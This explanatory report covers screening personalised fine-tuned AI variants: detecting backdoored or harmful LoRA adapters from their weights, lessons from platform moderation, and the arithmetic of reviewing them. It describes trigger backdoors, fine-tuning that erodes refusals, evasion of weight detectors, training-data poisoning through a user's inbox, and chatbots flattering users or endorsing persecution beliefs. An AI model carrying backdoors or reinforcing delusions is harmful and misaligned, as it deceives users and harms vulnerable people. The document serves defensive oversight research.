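Logistic regression, a common classifier, multiplies each measurement by a learned coefficient, adds the results to get a number z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 using 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose training produces z = 4 × concentration − 2 × entropy. X then scores 0.86 and Y scores 0.18, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag only X.

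The calculation takes little compute because, for a rank-16 adapter, the program can find the singular values from a 16 by 16 matrix instead of the full update, which may have millions of entries. But a concentrated update is not harmful in itself. An adapter that has learned to end every answer with a company's slogan might look much like X.

### Perfect scores on small tests

The first of the two error-free results concerns backdoors. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) made 600 adapters for each of three language models with two to three billion weights: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they trained a classifier and set its threshold on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on another 50 of each.

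The program examines four matrices in one late layer of the model. For each matrix, it computes the concentration, the entropy, the largest singular value, the overall size of the update and a measure of how extreme the individual entries are. The classifier therefore receives 20 numbers per adapter. It made no errors on any of the three models.

With only 50 harmless adapters per model, a detector that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 6% for any one model. The same is true of misses. Each model needed its own classifier. The most useful kind of measurement was concentration for Qwen, entropy for Gemma and the extremeness of the entries for Llama.

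The backdoors were also simple. In the paper's example, an adapter outputs "HACKED" whenever it sees a certain short token. A measure of concentration should pick up behavior that narrow. The test adapters came from the same datasets and types of attack as the training adapters, and none of the harmless ones came from the programming or classification datasets, although the paper's summary lists both. This matters because a classifier can do much worse on unfamiliar datasets, as Rane's did.

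In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tested whether an adapter's weights can show what it was trained for and whether the model will comply with harmful requests. Paul made 38 adapters for one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, including ten ordinary ones, eight trained towards harmful answers and six trained towards unhelpful ones. Paul trained the main classifier on 23 adapters, and it made no errors on 11 others.

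Paul, like the two papers discussed below, reports results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a fully reversed ranking. Paul's classifier had an AUROC of 1.00.

That result has a serious flaw. Paul trained the ordinary adapters by having the model imitate good answers, but trained the harmful and unhelpful ones by teaching it to prefer one answer to another. The classifier could therefore have scored perfectly by detecting the training method, without learning anything about harm. Comparing the harmful adapters with the unhelpful ones is a better test because they shared a method and settings. The classifier separated these perfectly too, but the test included only five of them.

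Paul then gave the models 330 harmful requests. The ordinary adapters complied with 11% on average, the unhelpful ones with 15% and the harmful ones with 27%. Across these 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. But nearly all of that correlation came from the gap between the ordinary adapters, which scored close to 0, and the other two groups, which both scored close to 1. A reviewer who relied on the score would have judged the unhelpful adapters to be as dangerous as the harmful ones.

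### Lawful stand-ins for illegal images

A classifier normally needs examples of what it is supposed to find, but researchers cannot make or collect adapters that generate child abuse images without legal and ethical problems. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute trained adapters on a lawful substitute, harmless computer-generated faces of children, youths and adults. They then tested whether the weights showed which age group each adapter had learned.

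Their method uses only the direction of the strongest component, u₁, which is the pattern that component adds to the output. It ignores the component's strength, σ₁. The direction reflects what the adapter has learned to draw, and it stays the same if someone makes the whole update stronger or weaker.

The largest experiment used 957 adapters for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. Of these, 300 covered the three age groups, and the rest covered subjects such as birds, scenes and textures. The researchers split the adapters into five parts, trained a classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating until every part had been tested. The AUROC was 0.976 across seven subject categories and 0.993 for telling the age groups apart. But when the classifier had to pick one category, it was right only 76% of the time on average across categories. It mostly confused natural subjects such as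 birds and scenes, and it recognised age most easily.

The direction of the update, u₁, was more informative than its strength. On the seven categories, u₁ alone scored 0.979, compared with 0.959 for the singular values and 0.850 for the overall size of the update. For age, u₁ also slightly outperformed a method that runs the model and reads its internal activity, which scored 0.967. Combining the two approaches gave the best results on the full set of categories, so a provider that can lawfully run a model may benefit from using both.

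A useful screen must also avoid flagging unrelated adapters. Africa and colleagues applied the age classifier to 627 adapters that had nothing to do with age, and its confidence in any age group never exceeded 70%. The classifier also detected age in adapters that revealed what they had learned only after a trigger, with an AUROC of 0.83. This is well above the chance level of 0.5, which the researchers' test with shuffled labels confirms. The paper gives the chance level as 0.33, but that is the accuracy expected from guessing among three groups.

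The main weakness is that the classifier detects a substitute, children as a subject, rather than sexual content. Nobody has tested it on a real illegal adapter. A personal variant that a parent trained on family photos might score high, while an illegal adapter might differ from the harmless ones in ways that lower its score. In a test with birds, the researchers found that the AUROC was 0.957 when training and test adapters came from the same two photo collections, but fell to 0.77 or 0.85 when the classifier was trained on adapters from one collection and tested on adapters from the other. They did not report a similar test with a second collection of faces.

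Even so, the method could help a host decide which adapters to refer to an authorised tester. Descriptions are a poor alternative because only 21% of the 63,288 image adapters the researchers found on a large hosting platform came with detailed training records.

### Detecting a small share of harmful training

Most adapters in these tests had a single purpose, but a user's training data might mix a few harmful examples with many ordinary ones. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined such mixtures in four language models with seven to eight billion weights each.

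For each model, they first trained three sets of 16 reference adapters: one to comply with harmful requests, one to refuse them and one to do ordinary tasks such as mathematics. They averaged the harmful updates into one reference and the other two sets into a second. Their program, TRACE, then finds the amounts of the two references, h and n, that best reproduce a new update when added together. Its score is

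h/(h + n).

If the best fit uses 0.2 of the harmful reference and 0.6 of the harmless one, the score is 0.25. The score measures direction and does not mean that 25% of the training data was harmful. For an eight-billion-weight model, comparing one adapter with all 48 references takes no more arithmetic than generating one word.

Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on 760 variants, ten per model at each of 19 proportions of harmful data. TRACE's score almost always rose with the proportion, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. They also measured how well TRACE separated partly harmful variants from harmless ones, and retested earlier methods, including Paul's. The table shows the average AUROC over the four models.

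| Harmful share of the training data | TRACE | Paul's measurements | Size of the update alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.500 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.583 | 0.513 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.570 | 0.605 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 0.540 | 0.665 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.723 | 0.910 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.828 | 0.963 |

The training sets had 100 examples each, so 1% means one harmful example. The figures for low proportions are based on ten harmful and ten harmless variants per model, and the comparison may understate how well Paul's method works, because Bao and colleagues had to modify it. But the wide gap suggests that Paul's perfect scores depended heavily on the adapters in that experiment.

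TRACE also passed a test that Paul's main result lacked. The researchers trained pairs of variants on the same harmful requests with the same settings, but taught one to comply and the other to refuse. At a 5% share, TRACE separated them with an AUROC of 0.998, so it responds to what the model learned to do, not simply to dangerous topics in the data. That would matter for a nurse or a security tester whose data is full of such topics.

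Backdoors were much harder to detect. TRACE had an AUROC of 0.232, so it usually ranked backdoored variants as less harmful than clean ones. After the researchers added 24 backdoored references for each model, the AUROC rose to 0.721, ranging from 0.563 to 0.990 across models. These backdoors produced toxic answers to many different instructions, which may be harder to spot than a fixed word. The test is also rough because it used only five clean comparison variants per model. Still, the results suggest that the perfect result of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues may not hold for other backdoors.

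### Rare violations and unfamiliar training

All four papers tested collections in which the harmful or target group was far more common than it would probably be in a provider's catalogue. AUROC does not depend on the mix, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a particular threshold would produce. When violations are rare, a false-alarm rate of 6%, which the backdoor test cannot rule out, would produce far more false alarms than real detections. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, a provider would need to screen about 3,000 harmless adapters without a false alarm. None of these papers did this, though it is feasible because harmless adapters are easy to make.

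Choosing a threshold may also be difficult. Bao and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, the length of training or the adapter's rank could shift all the scores up or down, although the order of the variants stayed nearly the same. So a threshold set for one training recipe could flag too many or too few variants made with another.

A completely different method of training may cause worse problems. Paul made some adapters by calculating their weights directly instead of training them. A classifier that had learned from trained adapters rated every one of these as healthier than every harmful or unhelpful adapter, an AUROC of 0.00. However, the calculated adapters turned out to be broken and produced only incoherent text, so this may say little about working adapters made in unfamiliar ways. (The first AI judge labelled nearly all of that text unsafe, while a second found none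 of it harmful, so behavioural tests can fail on strange variants too.)

A provider that trains every variant itself has an advantage over Hugging Face because it knows the base model and can use one training recipe throughout, so it can build matching references. It still cannot control what the variants learn from users' data. TRACE has also been tried only on imitation training, not on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

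Model size seems to be a smaller concern, at least within the range tested. TRACE worked about as well on models with 14 and 32 billion weights, though it was tested on only three variants at each proportion. None of the papers tested the largest commercial models, whose weights outsiders cannot examine.

People who know how a screen works may also try to evade it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that attackers would not adapt to their detector. Africa and colleagues found that their detector withstood several simple changes to the weights, but that two other techniques, whose details they withheld, were moderately effective at evading it. Even a mathematical proof that a pattern in the weights is stable does not establish everything the model can generate.

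### When the training data is innocent

The biggest gap in this kind of screening is variants that become unsafe by accident. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, some variants lost some of their refusals after training on ordinary data with nothing harmful added. A program that looks for signs of harmful training might find nothing in such variants.

In their backdoor study, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues labeled adapters trained on the general instruction sets Alpaca and Dolly as harmless. That label is correct with respect to backdoors, but training on Alpaca consistently weakened refusals in the main experiments of Cao and colleagues. The two studies used different base models, so the Alpaca adapters in the backdoor study may not have had this effect, and the study did not check. If they did, its classifier learned to approve variants that a safety reviewer would want to stop.

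TRACE might do better, because it compares an update with examples of harmful compliance rather than with a list of suspicious datasets. Bao and colleagues checked its scores against the behaviour of 300 variants, using four methods of getting models to answer harmful requests. The rank correlation between the score and the methods' success rate ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the model. But most of these variants differed in whether the researchers had trained them to comply, to refuse or to do ordinary tasks. Once the researchers accounted for this and for the length of training, the correlations fell to between −0.18 and 0.52. The score therefore indicates the purpose of the training much better than it predicts which of two similarly trained variants will behave worse.

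A provider would need that second ability for personal variants, most of which would presumably be trained on innocent data. Cao and colleagues' 138 variants would make a good test, because their compliance rates are already known. If TRACE gave higher scores to the variants that had lost their refusals, it could help a provider choose which variants to run. If it did not, the provider would still have to test the variants' behaviour.

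## What the cases share and what changes with private weights

The platforms review different things at different moments, but their records have similar gaps.

| Platform | What it reviews, and when | Who reports problems | Nearest published figure to an error rate | Main error left out | Who bears its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | Apps, before release | Users, outsiders who send legal notices | Removed apps restored: 423 after 26,305 appeals | Bad apps approved | People who install them |
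| Google Play | Apps, before and after release | Users, researchers, security firms | Share of devices with a known harmful app | Good apps blocked | Developers |
| Facebook and Instagram | Posts, mostly after publication | Users, campaign groups | Precision (91–92%) and prevalence | Share of violations missed | People who see the posts or are their targets |
| YouTube's Content ID | Videos, at upload | Rights holders | Disputes that uploaders won: 67% | Wrong claims nobody disputes | Uploaders |
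| GPT Store | Chatbots, before wide sharing | Users, researchers | None | Harmful chatbots let through | Users and third parties |
| Hugging Face | Models, mostly after a complaint | Users, journalists, researchers | None | Harmful models left up | People the models depict |

Apple's and YouTube's figures depend on people contesting decisions. A developer can appeal when Apple removes an app, but someone who loses money to an app that Apple approved cannot appeal the approval, so that mistake is never counted. Meta avoids part of this problem by checking a sample of its own removals.

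In one quarter, Meta's Oversight Board received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts Meta had removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, cited this figure in an interview with Hendrix (2022), in *The Sunday Show*, and saw no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times less accurate at removing posts than at leaving them up. People care more about their own posts. The ratio may also reflect how many decisions of each kind Meta makes, but either way it is a poor guide to where the errors are.

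Apple publishes appeal figures for closed developer accounts but not for closed customer accounts, and the owner of a personal variant would be a customer. In 2025 Apple closed 193,035 developer accounts, received 10,127 appeals and restored 499 accounts. It also closed 40.4 million customer accounts.

Platforms seem to work harder to correct an error when it harms someone with power over them. Record companies could sue YouTube, and payment firms could stop Civitai from selling its currency. Both platforms adopted broad measures that also caught acceptable material. Women depicted in deepfake models and people who lost money to scam ads had no such power.

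Wrongful blocks would probably hurt a provider of personal variants before wrongful approvals did. Appel (2024) noted in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* that prominent AI companies relied mainly on paid plans, while most social networks relied on advertising. Subscribers may cancel if they lose a variant for no good reason, but those who ask for harmful answers and get them have good reason to stay. That would push a provider towards leniency, whereas Apple has more reason to be cautious in doubtful cases.

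### Four items compared

| | Public post | App | Public adapter | Personal variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does reading the item reveal its behaviour? | Mostly | Partly | Hardly | Hardly |
| Can other people report it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they recognise it | Rarely |
| Is the user the victim, or does the user want the harmful output? | Readers may be victims or willing sharers | Usually the victim of a deception | Often wants it | Could be either, or both |
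| Can the platform withdraw it? | Yes, though copies may survive | Yes, and Google can reach installed copies | Not after someone downloads it | Yes, if the provider has the only copy |
| Does review invade privacy? | Little | Little | Little, unless it contains personal data | Potentially a great deal |

Someone who reads a post sees nearly all of it except the context, which can matter a lot. Douek gives the example of Russian accounts that posted Bernie Sanders colouring books around the 2016 American election. The pictures were harmless, but the accounts misrepresented who ran them and coordinated to spread certain posts. A reviewer can learn less from an app's files than from a post, because the developer can change the app's behaviour from a server, and less still from an adapter's weights.

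Even a personal variant's answers can be hard to judge without knowing the user. "Trust your instincts about them" is ordinary encouragement for someone who wants to leave a bad job, but it could be dangerous for someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them. A reviewer using a standard set of test prompts would treat the two cases alike.

### What one user will report

Platforms depend heavily on users to find problems. The Integrity Institute, a professional body for platform safety workers, writes that users almost always notice problems before the platform does. It also warns that having people check reports costs more as visible abuse increases.

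*Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) reports a survey of 13 people who worked, or had worked, for online services. The services ranged from a site with 2,000 monthly users to WhatsApp, with two billion, and all 13 used abuse reports. Respondents ranked user reports as the most useful way to detect nine of 12 types of abuse, including harassment, hate speech and self-harm. Automated scanning was the clear favourite only for child abuse images. The survey is small, dates from 2021 and records opinions rather than detection rates.

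Child abuse images may be an exception partly because the people who exchange them want them and have no reason to complain. Pfefferkorn did not ask respondents for their reasons, and points to missing or inadequate reporting tools as another possible cause. Douek describes a similar problem in the private groups where people talked before the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Members were happy to break the rules together, so a system that relied on their complaints was unlikely to work.

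A personal variant is like a private group with one member. The user may report it if it insults them or gives obviously bad advice, but a user who wants help with fraud will not report a variant that provides it. The victim could report the message, but would probably not know that an AI wrote it, let alone which variant.

Some users are harmed by answers they like. When Meta decided in January 2025 to wait for reports before acting on lesser violations, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director there, told Fortune (2025) that this worried him more than the end of fact-checking. He was concerned about subjects such as self-harm, bullying and harassment. Unlike someone who is being bullied, someone who feels understood by a chatbot that encourages self-harm may have no reason to complain.

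Ordinary chatbots provide some evidence of this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or take over decisions that depend on those values. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships or lifestyle.

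In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for these harms. Some of the conversations described in the research lasted more than 50 exchanges, with the AI writing romantic messages word for word and telling the user when to send them. Some users later regretted sending AI-drafted messages and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

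The study mostly measured potential harm, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. It also covered Claude rather than variants trained on one person's data. Even so, it is good evidence that users' approval right after an answer can be misleading. A provider could ask users again a few weeks later, when they have had time to notice any regrets.

Relatives sometimes notice what the user does not report. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an undated essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI team, describes a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had developed an intense relationship with one of its chatbots, died by suicide. A federal judge rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's answers, and the case settled in early 2026. Such lawsuits could make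 providers pay for more of the harm that review misses, but only after it has happened.

Having only one user does protect a variant in one way, because a rival or a hostile campaign cannot easily file false complaints about a variant it has never seen. Public apps are more exposed. Google blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews in 2025, including attempts to drag down an app's score.

### Privacy and the loss of outside checks

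Reviewing a personal variant could mean reading the emails, medical questions or private conversations that trained it. Testing only its answers is less intrusive, but a model can repeat parts of its training data, so a test prompt might reveal a diagnosis or a friend's secret. A provider could reduce this risk by having software judge the answers and keep only the verdicts.

Encrypted messaging services have faced a similar choice for years. CDT's *Outside Looking In* (2021) reviewed ways to find abuse when operators cannot read users' messages. It concluded that user reports and metadata (information about messages and accounts rather than their contents) were most likely to preserve privacy. Other methods of detecting content weakened encryption's guarantees.

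For a personal variant, metadata might include how often an output filter blocks its answers or whether its use suddenly jumps. But metadata doesn't reveal every kind of harm equally well. In Pfefferkorn's survey, all nine services that used metadata to detect abuse looked for spam and bots, but only a minority looked for self-harm. Bots can often be detected because they post too fast, while a person in distress may use a chatbot much as anyone else does.

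The comparison with encryption is also limited, because a provider ordinarily has to process the user's words in readable form to generate an answer. It could therefore inspect them if its rules and the law allowed, whereas an encrypted service has made inspection technically difficult.

Sharma and colleagues took a middle course by using Clio, a tool that groups conversations and describes what each group has in common, so researchers can study patterns without reading individual users' messages. This suits a provider that wants to know how common a problem is, but is less suited to finding one faulty variant, because a group description is useful only when many conversations resemble each other. Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could not follow how one person's exchanges changed over months.

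Privacy also makes it harder for people outside the company to find problems. Researchers found the forbidden permissions in Google's loan apps, the long-lived extensions in the Chrome Web Store and the deepfake adapters on Civitai because they could browse public catalogues. They could not browse a million private variants in the same way. Appel mentions data donation, in which users volunteer their records for research, but people who misuse their variants are unlikely to volunteer.

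### Where the provider has more control

Private weights are easier to govern than public ones once the provider knows something is wrong. A provider with the only copy of an adapter can stop loading it and answer the user's next request with the base model.

A provider that keeps dated copies of a variant can withdraw the current version and go back to last month's, so the user loses a few weeks of adaptation instead of everything. However, old copies also preserve what the variant learned from personal data, which is a problem if the user has asked the provider to delete that data.

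Deletion is simplest when everything learned from a user is stored in that user's adapter. A design by Sui and colleagues keeps only eight numbers for each person and stores nearly everything else in a shared pool. If a provider built that pool partly from a user's data, deleting the user's eight numbers would not remove that data's influence on the pool.

The provider loses all this control if customers can download their variants. A determined user could also train an open model on the same data, so the provider can only prevent harm done through its own service.

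The provider can also filter answers. A filter checks the text itself, so it can block a dangerous answer even from a variant that has lost its refusals. But it may act too late because, according to *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, most teams start showing an answer while the check is still running, assuming that most answers are fine. A provider could hold back a variant's answers until the check finishes, even if it doesn't do so for the base model, but this would make the variant's replies slower.

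Filters also make mistakes. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) describes how the image generator Midjourney tried to prevent sexualised pictures by banning words for parts of the reproductive system. A request containing "cervix" produced no image, whatever its purpose. A filter like that would defeat the purpose of a variant trained to help with gynaecology homework.

Finally, the provider runs the training, so it can exclude some data, limit how far a variant may move from the base model, and test a new version before it replaces the old one. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) argues from experience at TikTok and elsewhere that adding safety after release costs far more than building it in. Vykhrest gives no figures, but the claim is plausible here because a flaw in the training process could affect every variant made with it.

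### Douek's case for judging the system

Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that moderation at the scale of social media is more than a collection of individual cases. Many proposals for regulating social media treat a moderation decision like a small court case, in which the platform applies a rule to a post, tells the user why and hears an appeal. Douek therefore considers this picture misleading and argues that it produces "accountability theatre".

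The argument starts from the fact that mistakes are unavoidable. Douek estimated that Facebook had made about 300,000 removal decisions during the interview with Hendrix. Douek's earlier article, *Governing Online Speech*, concludes that the useful questions are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. Early in the pandemic, for example, Facebook's ban on mask advertisements also caught volunteers making masks. Looser enforcement would have spared the volunteers but let through more ads, possibly including some for counterfeit masks.

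The right balance can also change. Platforms have temporarily acted more aggressively against inflammatory posts before elections or when they feared unrest, accepting that they would wrongly remove more posts. Douek thinks this trade-off is reasonable to discuss, but says outsiders lack the data to check whether it works. A provider of variants could similarly apply a stricter filter to individual conversations when a user seems to be in crisis. Most users would never notice, since Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one interaction in 300.

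Douek also argues that individual appeals are a weak way to repair a system. The people who appeal are unrepresentative, and a successful appeal usually corrects one decision without fixing its cause, as happened with the Colombian police cartoon in Meta's matching bank.

Regulators should therefore look at decisions that platforms make before anyone posts. Douek's proposals include annual moderation plans, compliance reports and audits. They also include separating the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or government relations, as banks do with some of their functions. Meta's limit on how much revenue its advertiser-vetting team could cost the company shows why this separation might help. Before anyone relies on a provider's review of personal variants, it is worth asking whether the team that can withdraw a variant reports to the team that sells subscriptions.

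Design changes can sometimes work without removing any content. When Twitter began asking people whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it, 40% more of them opened it, by the company's own figures. Douek warns against requiring this feature by law, because it might not work on other platforms or in five years.

Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that Douek had attacked a position nobody held. Douek had drawn the supposed standard picture from eight works, one of them by Klonick. Klonick argues that researchers had described moderation as a complex system for two decades. Klonick also objects to treating individual decisions and the system as an either-or choice, because the decisions are part of the system and dismissing them could undo procedural protections that campaigners fought hard to win. Klonick does not accept Douek's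 proposal for a government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation either.

The cartoon case supports both scholars on the practical question, because Meta corrected its bank only after one user's appeal reached the Oversight Board. In her article, Douek herself accepts that individual errors can be an early sign of a wider failure.

Appeals may also be more useful for personal variants than for posts. Douek doubts that it helps to let people contest a Facebook decision for six months, because people have moved on by then. But someone who loses a variant trained on two years of their work continues to feel the loss until they get it back.

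Ari Waldman reviewed Douek's article favourably for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, but worries that plans and audits can become theatre too. A provider could publish an impressive description of its training process without ever measuring whether users come to harm. An audit is more convincing if it includes results, such as the share of sampled conversations in which a variant broke the rules.

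### How far the comparison with social media goes

Douek was writing about posts, but Appel's comparison of chatbots with social networks gives some reason to think the lessons also apply to AI. The two matched on 12 of the 21 features Appel compared. Both record what users do, learn their preferences, make decisions that outsiders cannot easily inspect, and moderate content. Appel concludes that for regulation, the differences are mostly of degree.

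Which features differ matters more than how many. Social networks connect users with each other, while one person usually talks to a chatbot alone. Chatbots also moderate before the user sees anything, and less visibly. Users whose post disappears can usually tell that something happened, but they may never know that a chatbot gave them a vaguer answer than it might have. Thousands of people who use a shared chatbot can at least compare their experiences, but the owner of a personal variant has nobody to compare with, which seems closer to a difference in kind.

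Gahntz thinks AI companies can still borrow a lot. For example, they could report how often they reject users' requests and why, as social networks report removals. This would be useful for variants too if the company gave separate figures for the base model. If a filter blocked 0.2% of the base model's answers and 2% of variants' answers to similar requests, the variants' training would need attention.

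Vykhrest also favours learning from platforms, but sees the harms as different in kind. Social networks mostly amplify what people write, whereas AI systems generate content, make decisions and increasingly act for their users. A personal variant that can send emails or spend money might do damage before anyone reviews its output.

*Speed-Running Content Moderation* goes further and calls the keep-or-remove decision the wrong question from the start. A social network company can intervene separately in posts, rankings and recommendations, whereas a chatbot's output all comes from the same weights. There is "no post to take down", only an answer the model is still generating, so the essay recommends putting most of the effort into training a model with good judgment. This advice calls for some caution because the author's company, Forum AI, sells evaluations of AI answers and says that its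 work mostly supports that training.

The essay's claim fits a single shared model better than it fits personal variants, because an adapter is a separate file that a provider can approve, block or withdraw. The provider therefore again faces something like a moderator's decision about a post, except that a variant can give a different answer to every question.

### Reviewing what the variants share

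If judging every post is the wrong approach, judging every variant may be too. A provider could instead review the parts that all its variants have in common:

1. It tests the base model and corrects its faults, since variants inherit many of them, as custom GPTs did.
2. It trains a set of trial variants on data like its customers', measures how their behaviour differs from the base model's, and adjusts the training process if refusals weaken.
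3. It runs the output filter on harmful and acceptable answers, including some from the weakened trial variants, to estimate its precision and recall.
4. It repeats the relevant tests whenever it changes the model, the training process or the filter.

With this approach, one correction can improve every variant, and nobody has to read a customer's data. It would also restore some of the outside scrutiny that private variants prevent, because an independent auditor could repeat all four steps with invented customers and compare the results with the provider's.

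A good process can still produce bad variants. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, the loss of refusals varied with the dataset and even the random seed, so a few successful trials would prove little. If 300 trial variants all passed, the failure rate among similar variants could still be about 1%, and real customers might not resemble the invented ones.

A filter would reduce the damage without making all variants equally safe. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful answers. If users make 1,000 harmful requests and the base model complies with 10, one harmful answer gets through. If a weakened variant complies with 500, 50 get through. Users would receive 50 times as many harmful answers from the variant as from the base model, and the provider would not know this from the filter's average catch rate.

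The provider could learn more by recording how often the filter stops each variant. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* similarly suggests using checks on users' requests more to understand what is happening than to block it. A high count would not prove that the variant was at fault, since its user might ask for more forbidden things. To find out which is the cause, the provider could run some of the same requests through the base model and compare the answers. But it would then be reviewing individual variants again, though only the suspicious ones.

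### Harm that starts with one person's data

Some harms would escape all of these checks because they come from a particular user. Suppose a man believes his colleagues are plotting against him and discusses it with his assistant every evening. He gives a thumbs-up to answers that agree with him and ignores the rest. If the provider trains his variant on these ratings, the variant will learn to agree with him more often, and next month's conversations will provide even more one-sided training data.

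The base model would pass its test because it was not trained on this man's data. The trial variants would reveal the problem only if one of the invented customers behaved as he does. An output filter might not flag any single answer, since telling someone that a colleague sounds unfair is usually harmless.

No published study seems to have measured this effect in personal variants, but parts of it have appeared in shared models. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which the AI endorsed elaborate stories of persecution, sometimes with the word "CONFIRMED", and found that some users then acted on such beliefs. They also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for harm. A provider therefore cannot assume that replacing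 the user's ratings with an automated judge would solve the problem.

Other people could also influence a variant through the user's data. If the provider trains it on the user's inbox, a fraudster could send messages designed to make it present a certain company as trustworthy. The user would have done nothing wrong and might not know why its advice had changed.

A provider could look for such changes by regularly giving the variant and the base model the same questions on subjects the user often raises. Software could compare the answers without showing them to staff, then tell the user that the variant now agrees with them much more often than the base model does and offer to switch back. That might help someone who hadn't noticed their variant drifting. The man in the example might well decline the offer, and a user who wanted help harming someone else would certainly decline it.

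## The arithmetic of reviewing one million personal variants

A provider that reviews individual variants, and not only the process that makes them, needs to know how many reviewers to hire and how many unsafe variants would still reach users. With no such service to measure, every input in this example is an assumption:

- The provider has 1,000,000 personal variants.
- 0.5% of them are unsafe.
- Automated triage flags 90% of the unsafe variants and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones.
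- A person spends 15 minutes on each flagged variant and always reaches the right verdict.

### What triage sends to reviewers

The catalogue contains 5,000 unsafe variants and 995,000 safe ones. Triage flags 4,500 of the unsafe variants and 19,900 of the safe ones, so reviewers receive 24,400 variants, of which only 18.4% are unsafe. Reviewing them takes 6,100 hours, or a month's work for about 38 people. If the provider retrained every variant monthly, it would need those 38 people permanently. Reviewing all one million variants would take 250,000 hours each time.

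The second column below changes one assumption, the share of variants that are unsafe.

| | 0.5% unsafe | 5% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe variants | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Correct flags | 4,500 | 45,000 |
| False flags | 19,900 | 19,000 |
| Precision | 18.4% | 70.3% |
| Unsafe variants missed | 500 | 5,000 |
| Hours of human review | 6,100 | 16,000 |

Precision rises from 18.4% to 70.3% with the same triage software, because correct flags increase tenfold while false flags hardly change. The software is 45 times as likely to flag an unsafe variant as a safe one (0.90/0.02), so a flag turns odds of 1 to 199 that a variant is unsafe into 45 to 199, and odds of 1 to 19 into 45 to 19. A rise in precision can be a bad sign, because the provider with the higher precision also releases ten times as many unsafe variants.

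Even 5% may be too low. Cao and colleagues found that 61% of their variants became substantially more compliant with harmful requests. A provider with similar results should fix its training before hiring anyone to review the variants.

Catching the remaining 500 takes much more reviewer time per variant. Suppose a looser threshold caught 99% of unsafe variants but flagged 10% of safe ones. Reviewers would receive 104,450 variants and spend about 20,000 extra hours to find 450 more unsafe ones. That is 44 hours for each additional unsafe variant, compared with 1.4 hours for each of the first 4,500.

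### What a clean sample of variants proves

A provider could also skip triage and examine a random sample. If p is the unsafe share, the chance that one randomly chosen variant is safe is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The provider wants a sample large enough that, with an unsafe share of p, a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

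Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. For an unsafe share of 0.1%, the exact answer is 2,995 variants and the approximation gives 3,000.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommended it to surgeons who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has had a complication. Engineers use the same calculation for batches of parts. In an example from the documentation for reliability, a software library, testing wears the parts out, so the factory has to sample. Testing doesn't wear out a variant, so the provider's only reason to sample is cost.

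If 3,000 randomly chosen variants are all safe, the provider can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the catalogue, or 1,000 variants, are unsafe. But it cannot tell the user of any of the 997,000 unexamined variants that theirs is safe. The result also does not show that any unsafe variants exist. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard method gives a lower limit of zero when a sample contains no failures.

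In the main example, a random sample of 3,000 variants from the whole catalogue would include about 15 unsafe ones, so a clean sample would be extremely unlikely. But only 500 of the 975,600 variants that triage passes are unsafe, so a random sample of 3,000 from that group would contain no unsafe variants about 21% of the time. The provider could then correctly claim an unsafe share below 0.1%, but it would be wrong to claim that triage had missed nothing.

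### From variants to prompts

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers know whether a variant is safe. In practice they judge it from a sample of its answers. The same formula applies, but p is now the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer. Kaur calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that a provider needs 29,956 answers, none of them harmful, to show with 95% confidence that a variant responds harmfully to fewer than 1 in 10,000 prompts. Testing all one million variants this way would take about 30 billion answers.

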